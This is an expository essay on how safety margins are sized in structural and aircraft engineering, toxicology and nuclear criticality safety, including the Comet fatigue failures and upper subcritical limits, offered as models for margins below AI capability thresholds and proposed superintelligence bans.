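# Safety factors in engineering, nuclear criticality and toxicology as models for AI capability buffers

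## What a safety margin is and what is needed to size one

A safety margin is the gap between a system's highest permitted operating level and the level at which it would fail or do serious harm. Structural engineers keep such a gap between the weight permitted on a bridge and the weight that would bring it down. Nuclear safety analysts keep stored fissile material below the point at which a chain reaction would sustain itself, and toxicologists keep the permitted dose of a chemical below the dose that makes people ill. AI policy now needs such a margin too, because several proposals would forbid AI systems beyond some level of ability.

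A rule of that kind has to stop development before the forbidden level. Ability tests are imprecise, so a system that scores just under the limit may be over it. Ability also increases in steps, because a developer trains and measures one model, then trains a stronger one, and can't inspect the levels in between. For example, the limit might be 100 on an imaginary scale, with tests that can be off by 5 either way and new models that each gain about 15. A developer whose latest model measures 90 would then probably exceed the limit with the next one, and would find out only after building it. To be safe, the developer would have to stop at a measured 80. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends leaving a margin below the intolerable level and, if a test result's confidence interval overlaps that level, testing a larger sample before concluding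 that the system is under it.

The levels in question are either capability thresholds or the limits set by proposed bans on superintelligence. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a policy requires new safeguards or a stop. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), would bar anyone from developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. Sanders and Casar's 2026 bill in the US Congress, which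 they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower limit. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

### Failure points, margins and proxies

Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, begin with a rule that many drivers know: on the highway, stay at least three seconds behind the car in front. The failure point here is the gap at which a driver can no longer stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard. Suppose that for one driver, in one car, it is a second and a half. The rule then leaves a margin of 1.5 seconds if we take the difference, or of 2 if we take the ratio. A margin in the form of a ratio is a safety factor. (For a following distance, more is safer. For loads and doses less is safer, so there the failure point goes on top of the fraction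 and the permitted level below.)

Safety margins are commonly expressed as either ratios or differences. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives an example of each. An engineer who builds a bridge with a safety factor of 2 has calculated that it will bear twice the greatest load it will carry in practice, which is a ratio. Air traffic rules keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which is a difference. A ratio makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, like weight or dose. Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. A difference doesn't require a true zero, but one unit must represent the same amount everywhere on the scale.

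The three seconds are also a proxy, a quantity that people can measure and use in place of the one they care about. The driver wants to avoid hitting the other car, which depends on speed, brakes, tyres, the road and attention. Drivers count to three because they can't work all this out while driving. AI rules also use proxies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this provision as a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum calls training computation an imperfect proxy for risk, since better methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it, and adds that capability is itself only an indirect proxy for risk. A limit on computation is thus two steps away from the harm, and a margin on the computation has to cover the imprecision of both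 steps.

How wide a safety margin should be depends on whether the estimate could be wrong because of variability or epistemic uncertainty. Variability is real difference between cases, such as some drivers reacting faster than others. Clausen and Cantwell suggest that a two-second rule would fail because it leaves too little room for people's widely varying reaction times. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, and it can be reduced. A driver who doesn't know how worn the brakes are, for example, can have a garage check them. *Uncertainty and Variability*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, illustrates the difference with body weight. Weighing everyone in a study gives a better average than guessing by eye, but it doesn't change the spread between people. A margin for variability is therefore permanent, while a margin for epistemic uncertainty can shrink as evidence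 comes in, provided that somebody is in a position to collect it.

In practice, neither end of the gap may be well known. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) gives the textbook definition of a margin for nuclear power plants, which is the difference or ratio between the value at which a component fails and the actual value in the plant. It then notes that in many cases engineers know neither number precisely, so they use the distance between a criterion set by the regulator and the value a computer model predicts. For the metal tubes that hold the fuel, one such criterion is a temperature of 1,200 °C. This criterion stands in for the physical requirement that the fuel keep a shape that coolant can still cool, and a tube at 1,200 °C has not necessarily lost that shape.

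Two years later, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) called safety margin "a fuzzy term" and divided it into two parts. The first runs from the plant's performance to the regulatory limit, and the second from that limit to the actual loss of function. The two parts can have different units. An operator demonstrates the first with every safety analysis, but the second depends on whether the regulator put the limit in the right place, which compliance cannot show. The distinction had practical importance because operators were raising power, extending plant lifetimes and burning fuel for longer. Together, such changes could reduce the original margins while the plant still met every requirement. The IAEA describes the same pressure. Better computer models reduce the uncertainty in a calculation, and several plants had used the room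 this gave them to raise their power without any change in the criteria. That may be reasonable, but it means that operators can use up a margin once it has been measured.

### Two fields with the same habit

Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* gives one definition for both the engineer's safety factor and the toxicologist's uncertainty factor: a number by which one multiplies or divides a variable such as load or dose to increase safety. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) found similar practices and problems in the two disciplines, but no sign that they had ever communicated with each other. The paper called for joint research and named three issues that the fields share: the difference between variability and epistemic uncertainty, the tails of distributions, and countervailing risks.

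Two curves can fit the same test data about equally well and still give very different estimates of rare failures. Suppose that a type of beam has an average strength of 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, and that the gamma and lognormal curves both fit the test data. The gamma curve puts 15.7 percent of beams below a strength of 80 and the lognormal puts 15.2 percent there, so the choice hardly matters for everyday purposes. But the gamma curve puts about 47 beams in a million below 40, while the lognormal puts about 3 there. A laboratory would have to break hundreds of thousands of beams to count such weak ones directly. Collapses come from this far end of the curve, where data are scarce. Hansson gives this as a major reason why engineers still use safety factors even for failures that they would, in theory, prefer to treat with probabilities.

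A safety margin has drawbacks, which can create countervailing risks. Hansson's encyclopedia entry uses trees as an example. A tree with a thick trunk can withstand storms even after insect damage, but it may lose the competition for light to taller trees that put less into their trunks. The entry also warns against reading too much into the size of a safety factor. Cutting a dose to a tenth cuts the risk to a tenth only if risk is proportional to dose, and nobody knows whether it is at very low doses.

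In computer science, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) adopted four general strategies from safety engineering, including safety reserves. It argued that the standard principles for training a statistical model do not address epistemic uncertainty at all.

### Hazards that have no meaningful probability

An obvious objection to margins of any kind is that engineers could instead calculate the probability of each failure, multiply it by the damage, and choose the design that best balances cost and safety. Engineers call these calculations probabilistic risk analysis, and they do a good deal of it. If this objection is right, a safety factor is a crude substitute for a calculation that nobody has yet done properly.

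Hansson's answer depends on what safety factors are for. Standard accounts of structural mechanics list five things they guard against: loads higher than expected, material worse than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. The first two are variability, and given enough data an engineer can put probabilities on them, at least away from the tails. The other three involve mistakes in the theory or in how people apply it, and a calculation cannot very well include a correction for the chance that it is itself wrong. People may also change their behaviour in response to a safety improvement. Drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later, and there was no sensible way to estimate that effect before anyone had tried the new brakes.

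Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat. The risk analysis puts the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson thinks the naval engineer should still include them, because the analysis may be mistaken, and if it is, the result may be a disaster. Lifeboats are a second barrier and not a margin, but Hansson applies the same reasoning to both, because each still helps when the failure is one the analyst did not think of. This is the argument for a residual allowance, the part of a margin that people keep for errors nobody has identified or measured.

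In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson judged probabilistic design and safety factors to be complementary. They considered probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and for checking what a safety measure achieves.

A more serious objection is that a safety factor can imply more certainty than the evidence supports. Clausen and Cantwell invent a case in which rats tolerate 4 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight. Under a rule that divides by ten, any dose below 0.4 milligrams per kilogram counts as safe for people. A statistical analysis of the same data, allowing for error in the rat study and for differences in sensitivity between rats and humans, gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about 0.15 to 33 for the highest harmless human dose. Some doses that the rule treats as safe could therefore be harmful. Clausen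 and Cantwell conclude that people use such rules when they must decide before better data are available, and that any resulting verdict of "sufficiently safe" is provisional.

Hansson's argument also leaves the size of the margin open. It shows that an engineer should keep something in reserve for the unknown, but it would support a factor of 1.5 as readily as one of 100. For some subjects, risk analysis lacks even a starting point. Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty*, considers fears that tiny self-directed machines might one day replace the human race, and observes that nobody knows whether such devices are feasible or what they would look like. Where engineers, nuclear analysts and toxicologists get the number for a margin depends on how they can answer four questions.

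### Four questions to put to each field

*Has anyone observed the failure point?* If people have broken the beam, they can measure the margin from a known point. Otherwise, they must infer the failure point from theory or from a different system, such as rats in place of people, and the inference introduces its own errors. *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines the numerator of a safety factor as the greatest burden "not believed to cause damage", so somebody must have grounds for that belief.

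Sizing a safety margin requires a scale for measuring distance from the failure point. The scale needs a unit, and moving away from the failure point must never make harm more likely. Clausen and Cantwell point out that toxicology's rule depends on this second condition, and that toxicologists dispute whether it holds, because some substances appear to cause more of a given harm at a low dose than at a higher one. If so, dividing the dose by a large number can increase the harm.

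If people have listed the sources of error and estimated each one, they can build the margin up piece by piece, and the residual allowance only has to cover what is left over. But even a long list can be incomplete. Nuclear designers had chosen a set of accidents that was supposed to be severe enough to cover all others. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed that more complicated sequences of events could fall outside that set.

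The margin in front of a limit can be thinner if the system can be brought back after passing it. A steam boiler has a valve that opens when the pressure climbs too high, and a train has a handle that stops it if the driver falls asleep. With devices like these, an overshoot need not become a disaster. Recovery also matters because people can refine a margin through experience only if someone survives the failures and can learn from them. Clausen and Cantwell note that many safety factors have been in use for a long time, and that people have presumably adjusted some of them gradually, in response to events and new research, until they seemed to work.

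## Tests to failure: safety factors in structures and aircraft

Structural engineers learn where failure begins by testing materials until they break. A laboratory pulls steel bars apart or crushes concrete cylinders, recording the stress at which each one fails, until it has a distribution of strengths. Designers then use a value near the bottom of that distribution. For aircraft alloys, the usual choices are the A-basis value, which 99 percent of the metal should exceed, and the B-basis value, which 90 percent should exceed, each with 95 percent confidence. Designers estimate loads from records, such as decades of wind and snow measurements or accelerometer readings from aircraft in flight.

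An engineer can turn these figures into a safety margin with a single factor or with several. Suppose a floor beam breaks at 300 units of load and is expected to carry at most 150. The single safety factor is 2. With separate factors, the engineer might multiply the load by 1.5, which gives 225, and divide the strength by 1.2, which gives 250. The beam passes because 250 is more than 225. Separate factors let the engineer leave more room for quantities that are harder to predict. The weight of a concrete floor is easier to predict than the weight of the crowd that will stand on it, so the crowd gets the larger factor. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) describes how building codes moved from one simple number to complex systems of these partial factors. It also remarks that it is strange to calculate stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add 50 to 100 percent.

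Aircraft designers still use one main safety factor. They first set a limit load, the highest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service. US regulations then require them to multiply the limit load by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The structure must withstand the limit load without permanent deformation and the ultimate load without breaking.

Manufacturers check this with a static test. They mount a complete airframe in a rig, bend its wings with hydraulic jacks up to the ultimate load, and often continue until something breaks. Boeing broke the wings of a 777 in 1995 at 154 percent of limit load. A wing of the Airbus A380 broke in 2006 at about 145 percent, slightly short of the required 150 percent, and Airbus had to strengthen it. The prediction for the A380 had overestimated the wing's strength by only a few percent, but Airbus did not discover the error until the test.

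### Where the 1.5 came from

According to Hansson, the term "factor of safety" goes back at least to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Aviation began with a larger margin. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history written for the US Air Force, quotes a 1900 letter in which Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight.

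By the 1920s American designers assumed that their aircraft had a safety factor of about 2, but no rule kept pilots to half the design load. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled out of a dive at 7.8 g in a fighter designed to withstand 8.5 g, a factor of about 1.1.

In 1930 engineers measured the loads on the tail of another fighter, the PW-9, and found that they reached two-thirds of the design value. The first report on the tests assumed that a factor of 2 was necessary and concluded that designers should allow for higher loads. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5 and concluded that the same measurements supported it. Muller and Schmid point out that each conclusion depended on the factor assumed, and that there were too few data to decide between the two factors.

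The US Army Air Corps applied the lower factor, 1.5, to tail loads in 1930 and made it a general requirement in 1934. By then, aircraft were regularly flying at two-thirds of their design load or more without ill effect. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps's structural specification, later called the factor "an opinion" about what was typical of flying in service. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, liked 1.5 because it allowed higher loads in service than a factor of 2 and did not penalise any existing aircraft.

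In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen reject the explanation many engineers have learned, that the factor of 1.5 came from the ratio between the stress that breaks aluminium and the stress that permanently bends it. The Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails before the alloy with that ratio came into use, and the ratios for other aircraft materials of the period ran from 1.25 to 1.85.

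The 1.5 safety factor for aircraft came from watching many similar aircraft fly under heavy loads without breaking apart, not from an acceptable chance of failure. That is fairly good evidence, but it takes a large fleet to produce, and it applies best to aircraft like the ones in the fleet.

### What the extra strength is for

Engineers disagree about which errors the 1.5 factor covers. Hansson includes weak material, imperfect theory and human error among the things that safety factors in general guard against. Zipay and colleagues, who worked on structures at NASA, say the aircraft factor covers only loads above the limit load, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analyst assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the stress analysis, bad design, variation in the metal or manufacturing errors. If the factor happens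 to save a wing with a wrongly drilled hole, they call that serendipity. Yet in 1939, a senior Air Corps engineer who was considering lowering the factor was dissuaded by the argument that it covered fatigue and inaccurate stress analysis, among other things.

The two positions are compatible if Hansson is describing what extra strength does and Zipay and colleagues are advising designers not to count on it. Extra strength does help against errors of every kind, as Hansson argues, but the A-basis and B-basis values already allow for weak metal, and quality control addresses manufacturing errors. An analyst who relies on the safety factor to cover a rough calculation uses up strength that the aircraft may need in a storm.

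Aircraft sometimes exceed their limit loads. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, in turbulence far beyond what its designers had allowed for. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5 g, but its crew recovered control.

Extra strength adds less weight than one might expect. Zipay and colleagues calculate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4 percent of an aircraft's structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 would save 10.5 percent. They also give a simple way to estimate how a lower factor affects safety. It assumes that loads follow a normal distribution, that the limit load lies three standard deviations out, and that the structure breaks at exactly the ultimate load. Under these assumptions, a structure with a factor of 1.5 breaks at 4.5 standard deviations, which about 3 loads in a million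 would exceed. With a factor of 1.4 it breaks at 4.2, which about 13 in a million would exceed, so saving 4 percent of the weight makes failure about four times as likely.

Spacecraft use a factor of 1.4, and its origin is a little worrying. It comes from a study for the booster of the X-20, a planned US Air Force spaceplane. The study combined a factor of 1.4 against breaking with a factor of 1.1 against permanent bending, and engineers were supposed to use both. NASA's programmes later accepted the 1.4 with no extra allowance for bending, though they compensated in other ways, such as updating the flight software on launch day to keep the loads down.

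Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that a calculated safety factor of 2 was enough for small modifications to payloads that had already passed a full strength test. This often became an unofficial rule for structures that had never been tested at all. Other programmes had used higher factors, such as 3 for Skylab's untested launch shroud. Zipay and colleagues consider it unacceptable to use a factor of 2 to justify skipping tests, because no factor makes up for misunderstanding how the load travels through a structure.

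### The reliability index

A safety factor compares two typical values, and so it leaves out how much the strength and the load vary. The reliability index brings the variation in. Take a structure's strength and subtract the load on it. If the result is below zero, the structure fails. The average result is the mean strength minus the mean load. If strength and load vary independently of each other, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, so the standard deviation of the result is the square root of that sum. The index, written β, is the number of these standard deviations between the average result and zero:

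β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Suppose that the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the strength averages 200 with a standard deviation of 30. Then β is (200 − 100) / √(30² + 20²), or about 2.77. If both quantities follow normal curves, the chance of failure is the area of the normal curve more than 2.77 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.3 percent.

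If the strength varies more, with a standard deviation of 60, the averages are the same and the safety factor is still 2, but β falls to 1.58 and the chance of failure rises to nearly 6 percent, about twenty times as high. A design with a lower safety factor can be safer than one with a higher factor if its material and loads are consistent enough, as the last row of the table shows.

| Mean strength (standard deviation) | Mean load (standard deviation) | Safety factor | β | Chance of failure |
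|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (30) | 100 (20) | 2 | 2.77 | 0.28% |
| 200 (60) | 100 (20) | 2 | 1.58 | 5.7% |
| 150 (10) | 100 (10) | 1.5 | 3.54 | 0.02% |

A factor of 2 therefore means little unless you know the spread. Modern building codes deal with part of this problem by applying their partial factors to cautious values instead of averages. For strength, the cautious value is typically one that 95 percent of specimens exceed. In the first row of the table, that value is 151, which is above 133, the load that 95 percent of cases stay below. In the second row it is only 101, so the design fails the check even without a partial factor.

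The percentages in the table are less certain than the index because they depend on the normal curve. Lognormal curves with the same averages and standard deviations would cut the 5.7 percent to about 2.9 percent. The standard deviations may also be wrong. A standard deviation of 60 could be real variability between beams or a guess from a handful of tests, and the formula gives the same result either way.

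### Should probabilities replace factors?

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that engineers should drop the safety factor and design directly for a probability of failure. It holds that no single value of the factor has engineering significance, because strength divided by load varies from case to case, and that the only rational measure of safety is the probability that the structure fails. A probability also lets engineers compare a structure that needs every member with one that can lose a member and still stand. Hansson quotes another supporter, T. L. Zhu, who thought reliability a much more reasonable basis for design and expected safety factors to remain in use only while data on loads and materials were lacking.

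Doorn and Hansson, who want engineers to keep both methods, do not think the obstacle is temporary. They argue that in most applications, uncertainty prevents the analysis from giving an objective probability of failure or an objective value for the damage. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

Some of the best evidence for their view comes from a supporter of probabilistic design. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* reports that two codes can be about equally justifiable and still imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. It concludes that engineers urgently need one standard code. A standard code would make calculations comparable, which is useful for ranking designs, but the calculated probability still wouldn't be a forecast of how many buildings will collapse.

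In practice, engineers combine target probabilities with safety factors. Köhler (2021), in *Aspects of Structural Safety*, cites the international standard that defines structural safety by a "specified level of reliability", so the goal is a probability. Most designers never calculate that probability and just apply partial factors, which code committees choose so that ordinary designs should reach a target reliability index. For ordinary buildings in Europe, the target is 3.8 over fifty years, or a nominal chance of failure of about 7 in 100,000. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, notes that the underlying theory should in principle account for every uncertainty, but that engineers still rely on quality assurance and robustness.

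Gross errors in design or construction are a reason not to put too much faith in either method. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about the European codes, argued that such errors are the greatest danger to the public and that attention to partial factors disguises them. Raising a factor from 1.4 to 1.5 does little to protect a building whose engineer left out a load, and a probability of failure calculated from good test specimens does not include the chance that the builder used the wrong steel.

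### The Comet's pressure cabin

The de Havilland Comet entered service in 1952 as the first jet airliner with a pressurised cabin. Its makers knew they were doing something new and went well beyond the rules. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, regulations called for a cabin designed for twice its working pressure and tested to 1.33 times that pressure, while De Havilland designed for 2.5 times and tested to twice.

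In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. De Havilland modified every part that anyone thought might have caused the crash, but nobody considered fatigue of the fuselage. Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the metal by itself. The Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, after only 900 pressurised flights, and 21 people died.

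Investigators then put a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized and depressurized its cabin to simulate flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 real flights, and after another 1,830 simulated ones the fuselage split at the corner of a squarish hatch window. De Havilland had calculated that the average stress near such corners was less than half what the metal could bear, and had preferred to trust tests over more detailed calculations. The stress at the corner itself turned out to be far higher than the average.

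In 1953 De Havilland tested a prototype fuselage for fatigue. It failed after 16,000 cycles of pressure, which seemed ample for a planned life of 10,000. But De Havilland had earlier pumped the same fuselage up to twice the working pressure. Kobayashi and Terada explain in *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea* that this overload permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal compressed the stretched part, which made it slower to crack. The aircraft that carried passengers had never been overloaded in this way, and they lasted for about 1,000 flights.

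The cabin was as strong as its designers intended and could hold twice the working pressure. But its failure depended on the number of flights as well as on the pressure. De Havilland believed it had a safety factor of 1.6 on the number of flights, but the true figure was about 0.1. More strength might have delayed the cracks, but no one could have worked out from a factor on pressure how long the cabin would last. The test that proved the pressure margin had also spoiled the evidence about fatigue. Since 1956, British rules have required manufacturers to do the fatigue test on a cabin not already used for strength tests.

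### Inspecting for cracks

The Comet had a safe-life design, in which the manufacturer estimates how many flights a part can make and replaces or repairs it before then. Safety depends on that estimate being right. Boeing designed the 707 with alternative paths for the load if a part failed and with features to stop cracks from spreading. Both ideas later contributed to damage tolerance, in which engineers assume that the structure already has cracks. The US Air Force adopted this approach in 1972. FAA (2007) describes it as a way of evaluating how cracks grow and how much strength the structure has left, and the agency has required it for new types of airliner since 1978.

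Engineers first assume that a part contains the largest flaw that factory inspectors could plausibly miss. They then use tests and calculations to work out how a crack would grow from it with each flight. The time available for finding the crack is the number of flights it takes to grow from the smallest size an inspector can reliably detect to the critical size, at which the part could suddenly break.

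The usual rule is to inspect at intervals of no more than half the time a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical, which gives inspectors at least two chances to find it. For example, if a crack becomes detectable after 10,000 flights and critical after 18,000, the airline has to inspect at least every 4,000 flights. An inspector who misses one such crack in ten would miss only one in a hundred over two inspections, if the inspections are independent. They may not be if the crack is behind a bracket that isn't removed for either inspection.

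The first inspection is timed by a separate calculation, which FAA (1998) proposed basing on how long a crack would take to grow from a manufacturing defect. The proposal also called for enough full-scale fatigue testing to rule out widespread cracking during the aircraft's planned life. Widespread cracking matters because many small cracks can join up, and a calculation for a single crack then no longer applies.

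Damage tolerance thus moves the safety margin from load to time. It also relies less on predicting exactly when cracks will appear, because an early crack does no harm if somebody finds it and repairs the part. But it works only where cracks grow slowly enough and inspectors can see them. Inspectors can't reach some parts, and in others the critical crack is too small to detect. For those parts, the Air Force returns to a plain safety factor, requiring that a crack take at least two design lifetimes to become critical. AFGROW's *Slow Crack Growth Structure*, part of an online handbook for aircraft engineers, explains that the factor of 2 allows for variation in materials, manufacturing quality and the reliability of inspections.

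## Benchmark experiments: limits below nuclear criticality

Uranium-235 and plutonium can sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron splits one of their nuclei, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and each of these may split another nucleus, be absorbed without splitting one, or escape. Fuel plants handle these materials in tanks, pipes and storage racks, usually without a reactor's shielding, and a chain reaction there can kill people standing next to it. The analysts who try to prevent this know exactly where the failure point lies on their scale, but they usually can't measure how close a particular tank is to it.

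Criticality is measured by k-effective, the ratio of neutrons in one generation of a chain reaction to those in the generation before. At 0.9, a thousand neutrons lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. At 1, the reaction sustains itself, and physicists call the system critical. Above 1, it grows, and because a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, it can surge before anyone has time to respond. The threshold of 1 follows from the definition, since a population that exactly replaces itself neither grows nor shrinks. Nobody had to find it by experiment, the way engineers find the strength of a beam by breaking it.

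One neutron released into a system below 1 produces on average k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. The total, counting the original neutron, is 1 + k + k² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). This is 2 at a k-effective of 0.5, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The same step therefore matters far more near the limit: going from 0.50 to 0.54 raises the total from 2 to about 2.2, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by five. (The sum applies to any process that feeds on its own output, including AI systems that help to build their successors, if each round yields a constant fraction of the one before.)

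### Checking the computer against experiments

K-effective depends on a system's shape, its materials and the energy of its neutrons. More neutrons escape from a narrow pipe than from a round tank that holds the same solution. Water tends to raise k-effective because its hydrogen slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. Analysts calculate k-effective with a computer code, typically one that simulates a large number of neutrons. The code relies on cross sections, which are measured probabilities that a neutron of a given energy will react with a given nucleus. Both the code and the cross sections contain errors.

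To measure the code's errors, analysts run it on systems whose k-effective they already know. In a critical experiment, physicists adjust a laboratory assembly, for example by adding fuel or water, until the reaction just sustains itself. The assembly's k-effective is then about 1, whatever it is made of. If the code gives 0.995, its result is too low by 0.005. Physicists have carried out thousands of these experiments, and an international handbook contains reviewed descriptions of many.

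The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a guide to current practice in 2025, which researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote. NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, also known as NUREG/CR-7311, describes a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. The analyst describes the system in question, both in normal use and after any plausible mishap.
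2. The analyst picks critical experiments that resemble it. It is not unusual to use dozens or hundreds.
3. The analyst calculates k-effective for each experiment, with the same code, cross sections and settings as for the plant. The average difference from 1 is the bias.
4. The analyst works out the uncertainty in the bias from the scatter of the results and the errors in the experiments themselves.
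5. Starting from 1, the analyst takes off the bias, the uncertainty and a residual allowance for errors that nobody has identified.

The result is the upper subcritical limit, the highest calculated k-effective that the plant may accept as safely below 1. Suppose that the bias is −0.005, the uncertainty is 0.010 and the residual allowance is 0.05:

upper subcritical limit = 1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.05 = 0.935

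The limit is 0.935, so a storage rack with a calculated k-effective of 0.930 passes and one with 0.940 fails, although the best estimate of the second rack's true k-effective is only 0.945. (The simulation also has some random error, so analysts add two standard deviations of it to the calculated value before they compare it with the limit.) The limit is 0.065 below 1. The measured errors account for 0.015 of this margin. The other 0.05, more than three-quarters of the margin, is the residual allowance for things that the validation may have missed.

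The uncertainty usually has to meet a "95/95" standard, meaning 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of comparable results lie above a certain value. One simple way to meet it is to run 59 experiments and use the lowest result as that value. The chance that all 59 miss the worst 5 percent of cases is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent.

That calculation assumes that the experiments are independent, and often they aren't. A laboratory tends to run them in series with the same fuel and equipment, so an error in the description of the fuel affects every result. In *Upper Subcritical Calculations Based on Correlated Data*, Sobes, Rearden and colleagues took 30 experiments from an earlier validation and assumed that 10 percent of the uncertainty in each was common to all of them. The limit fell by about 0.0045 on average, nearly as much as the whole bias in the example above. They used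 10 percent only for demonstration, and estimates of how much uncertainty similar experiments share ran from almost none to 80 percent. NRC's 2025 report acknowledges that ignoring the overlap makes the uncertainty look too small, but there is still no standard way to measure the overlap, and none of the report's main methods corrects for it. In practice, the residual allowance has to cover this error, even though specialists know about it and know its direction.

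### When the experiments run out

Validation also gets weaker as the plant becomes less like the experiments. An appendix to the 2025 report analyzes 180 experiments on uranium-233, which, like uranium-235, can sustain a chain reaction. In these experiments, the code's error depended on the energy of the neutrons causing fission. The table gives the results for three hypothetical systems. The last column includes a residual allowance of 0.05, which the appendix leaves out.

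| Typical neutron energy (electronvolts) | What the code gives for a critical system | Margin for bias and its uncertainty | Upper subcritical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.006 | 0.016 | 0.934 |
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.024 | 0.926 |
| 50 | 0.973 | 0.046 | 0.904 |

None of the experiments had an energy above about 10 electronvolts, so the figures for 50 electronvolts come from extending a fitted line past the end of the data. The margin for measured errors is about three times as large there as at 0.05 electronvolts. A larger margin is appropriate, but the calculation assumes that the error keeps growing along the same line, which no experiment has tested. In 2006 the NRC issued guidance for staff who review such limits at plants that enrich uranium or make fuel. The guidance, part of the NRC's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities*, cites a rule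 that analysts should find more experiments if they would otherwise have to extrapolate by more than 10 percent. Over larger distances, the physics may change in ways that can't be predicted from the data.

Sometimes the experiments an analyst needs don't exist. Spent reactor fuel contains fission products, the fragments of split nuclei, and some of these absorb neutrons. In the 1980s French researchers ran 156 experiments with rods that imitated the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel but contained no fission products. When an absorber hasn't been tested, an analyst can leave it out of the model, if the calculated k-effective is still acceptable without it, or subtract a further margin.

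The size of that further margin may be little more than a convention. The 2025 report gives the example of a panel heavily loaded with boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. The boron cross sections are uncertain by no more than 2 percent, and the report suggests calculating the effect of a 10 percent change and subtracting it. It describes the choice of five times the uncertainty as "purely arbitrary" and easy to defend.

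### Why a favourable bias gets no credit

In the first row of the table, the code gives a k-effective of 1.006 for systems whose true value is 1. This overestimate is an error on the safe side. An analyst could in principle correct for it by raising the limit by 0.006, but the appendix sets the bias to zero, as did the method in an earlier handbook, NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001).

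The NRC's 2006 guidance explains that taking credit for a favourable bias would weaken the limit without a clear understanding of why the code is wrong. For example, a code might overestimate k-effective because two errors partly cancel, and a plant that differs from the experiments might have only the error that underestimates it. The industry standard permits the credit if the experiments very closely resemble the plant, but the NRC has generally refused it and considers exceptions case by case.

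The 2025 Oak Ridge report expresses some doubt about this. It points out that an analyst can also underestimate an unfavourable bias, which is just as dangerous, and that the remedy in both cases is to use experiments that closely match the plant. The statistics are indeed the same, but a plant that forgoes a real correction loses only some storage space, while one that applies a false correction uses up part of its margin. That seems a good enough reason to treat the two differently.

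### The "arbitrary margin"

The NRC formally calls the residual allowance the minimum margin of subcriticality. According to its 2006 guidance, the industry also calls it the administrative margin, or the "arbitrary margin". Before then, there was almost no guidance on how to choose it, and the NRC had approved quite different values for different plants.

For typical plants handling low-enriched uranium (up to 10 percent uranium-235), the NRC had generally accepted an allowance of 0.05 without a detailed justification. The guidance keeps that figure if the validation is sound and the plant uses no unusual materials or technology. It gives no general figure for highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Plants with highly enriched uranium have had larger allowances because that material's k-effective responds more strongly to small changes.

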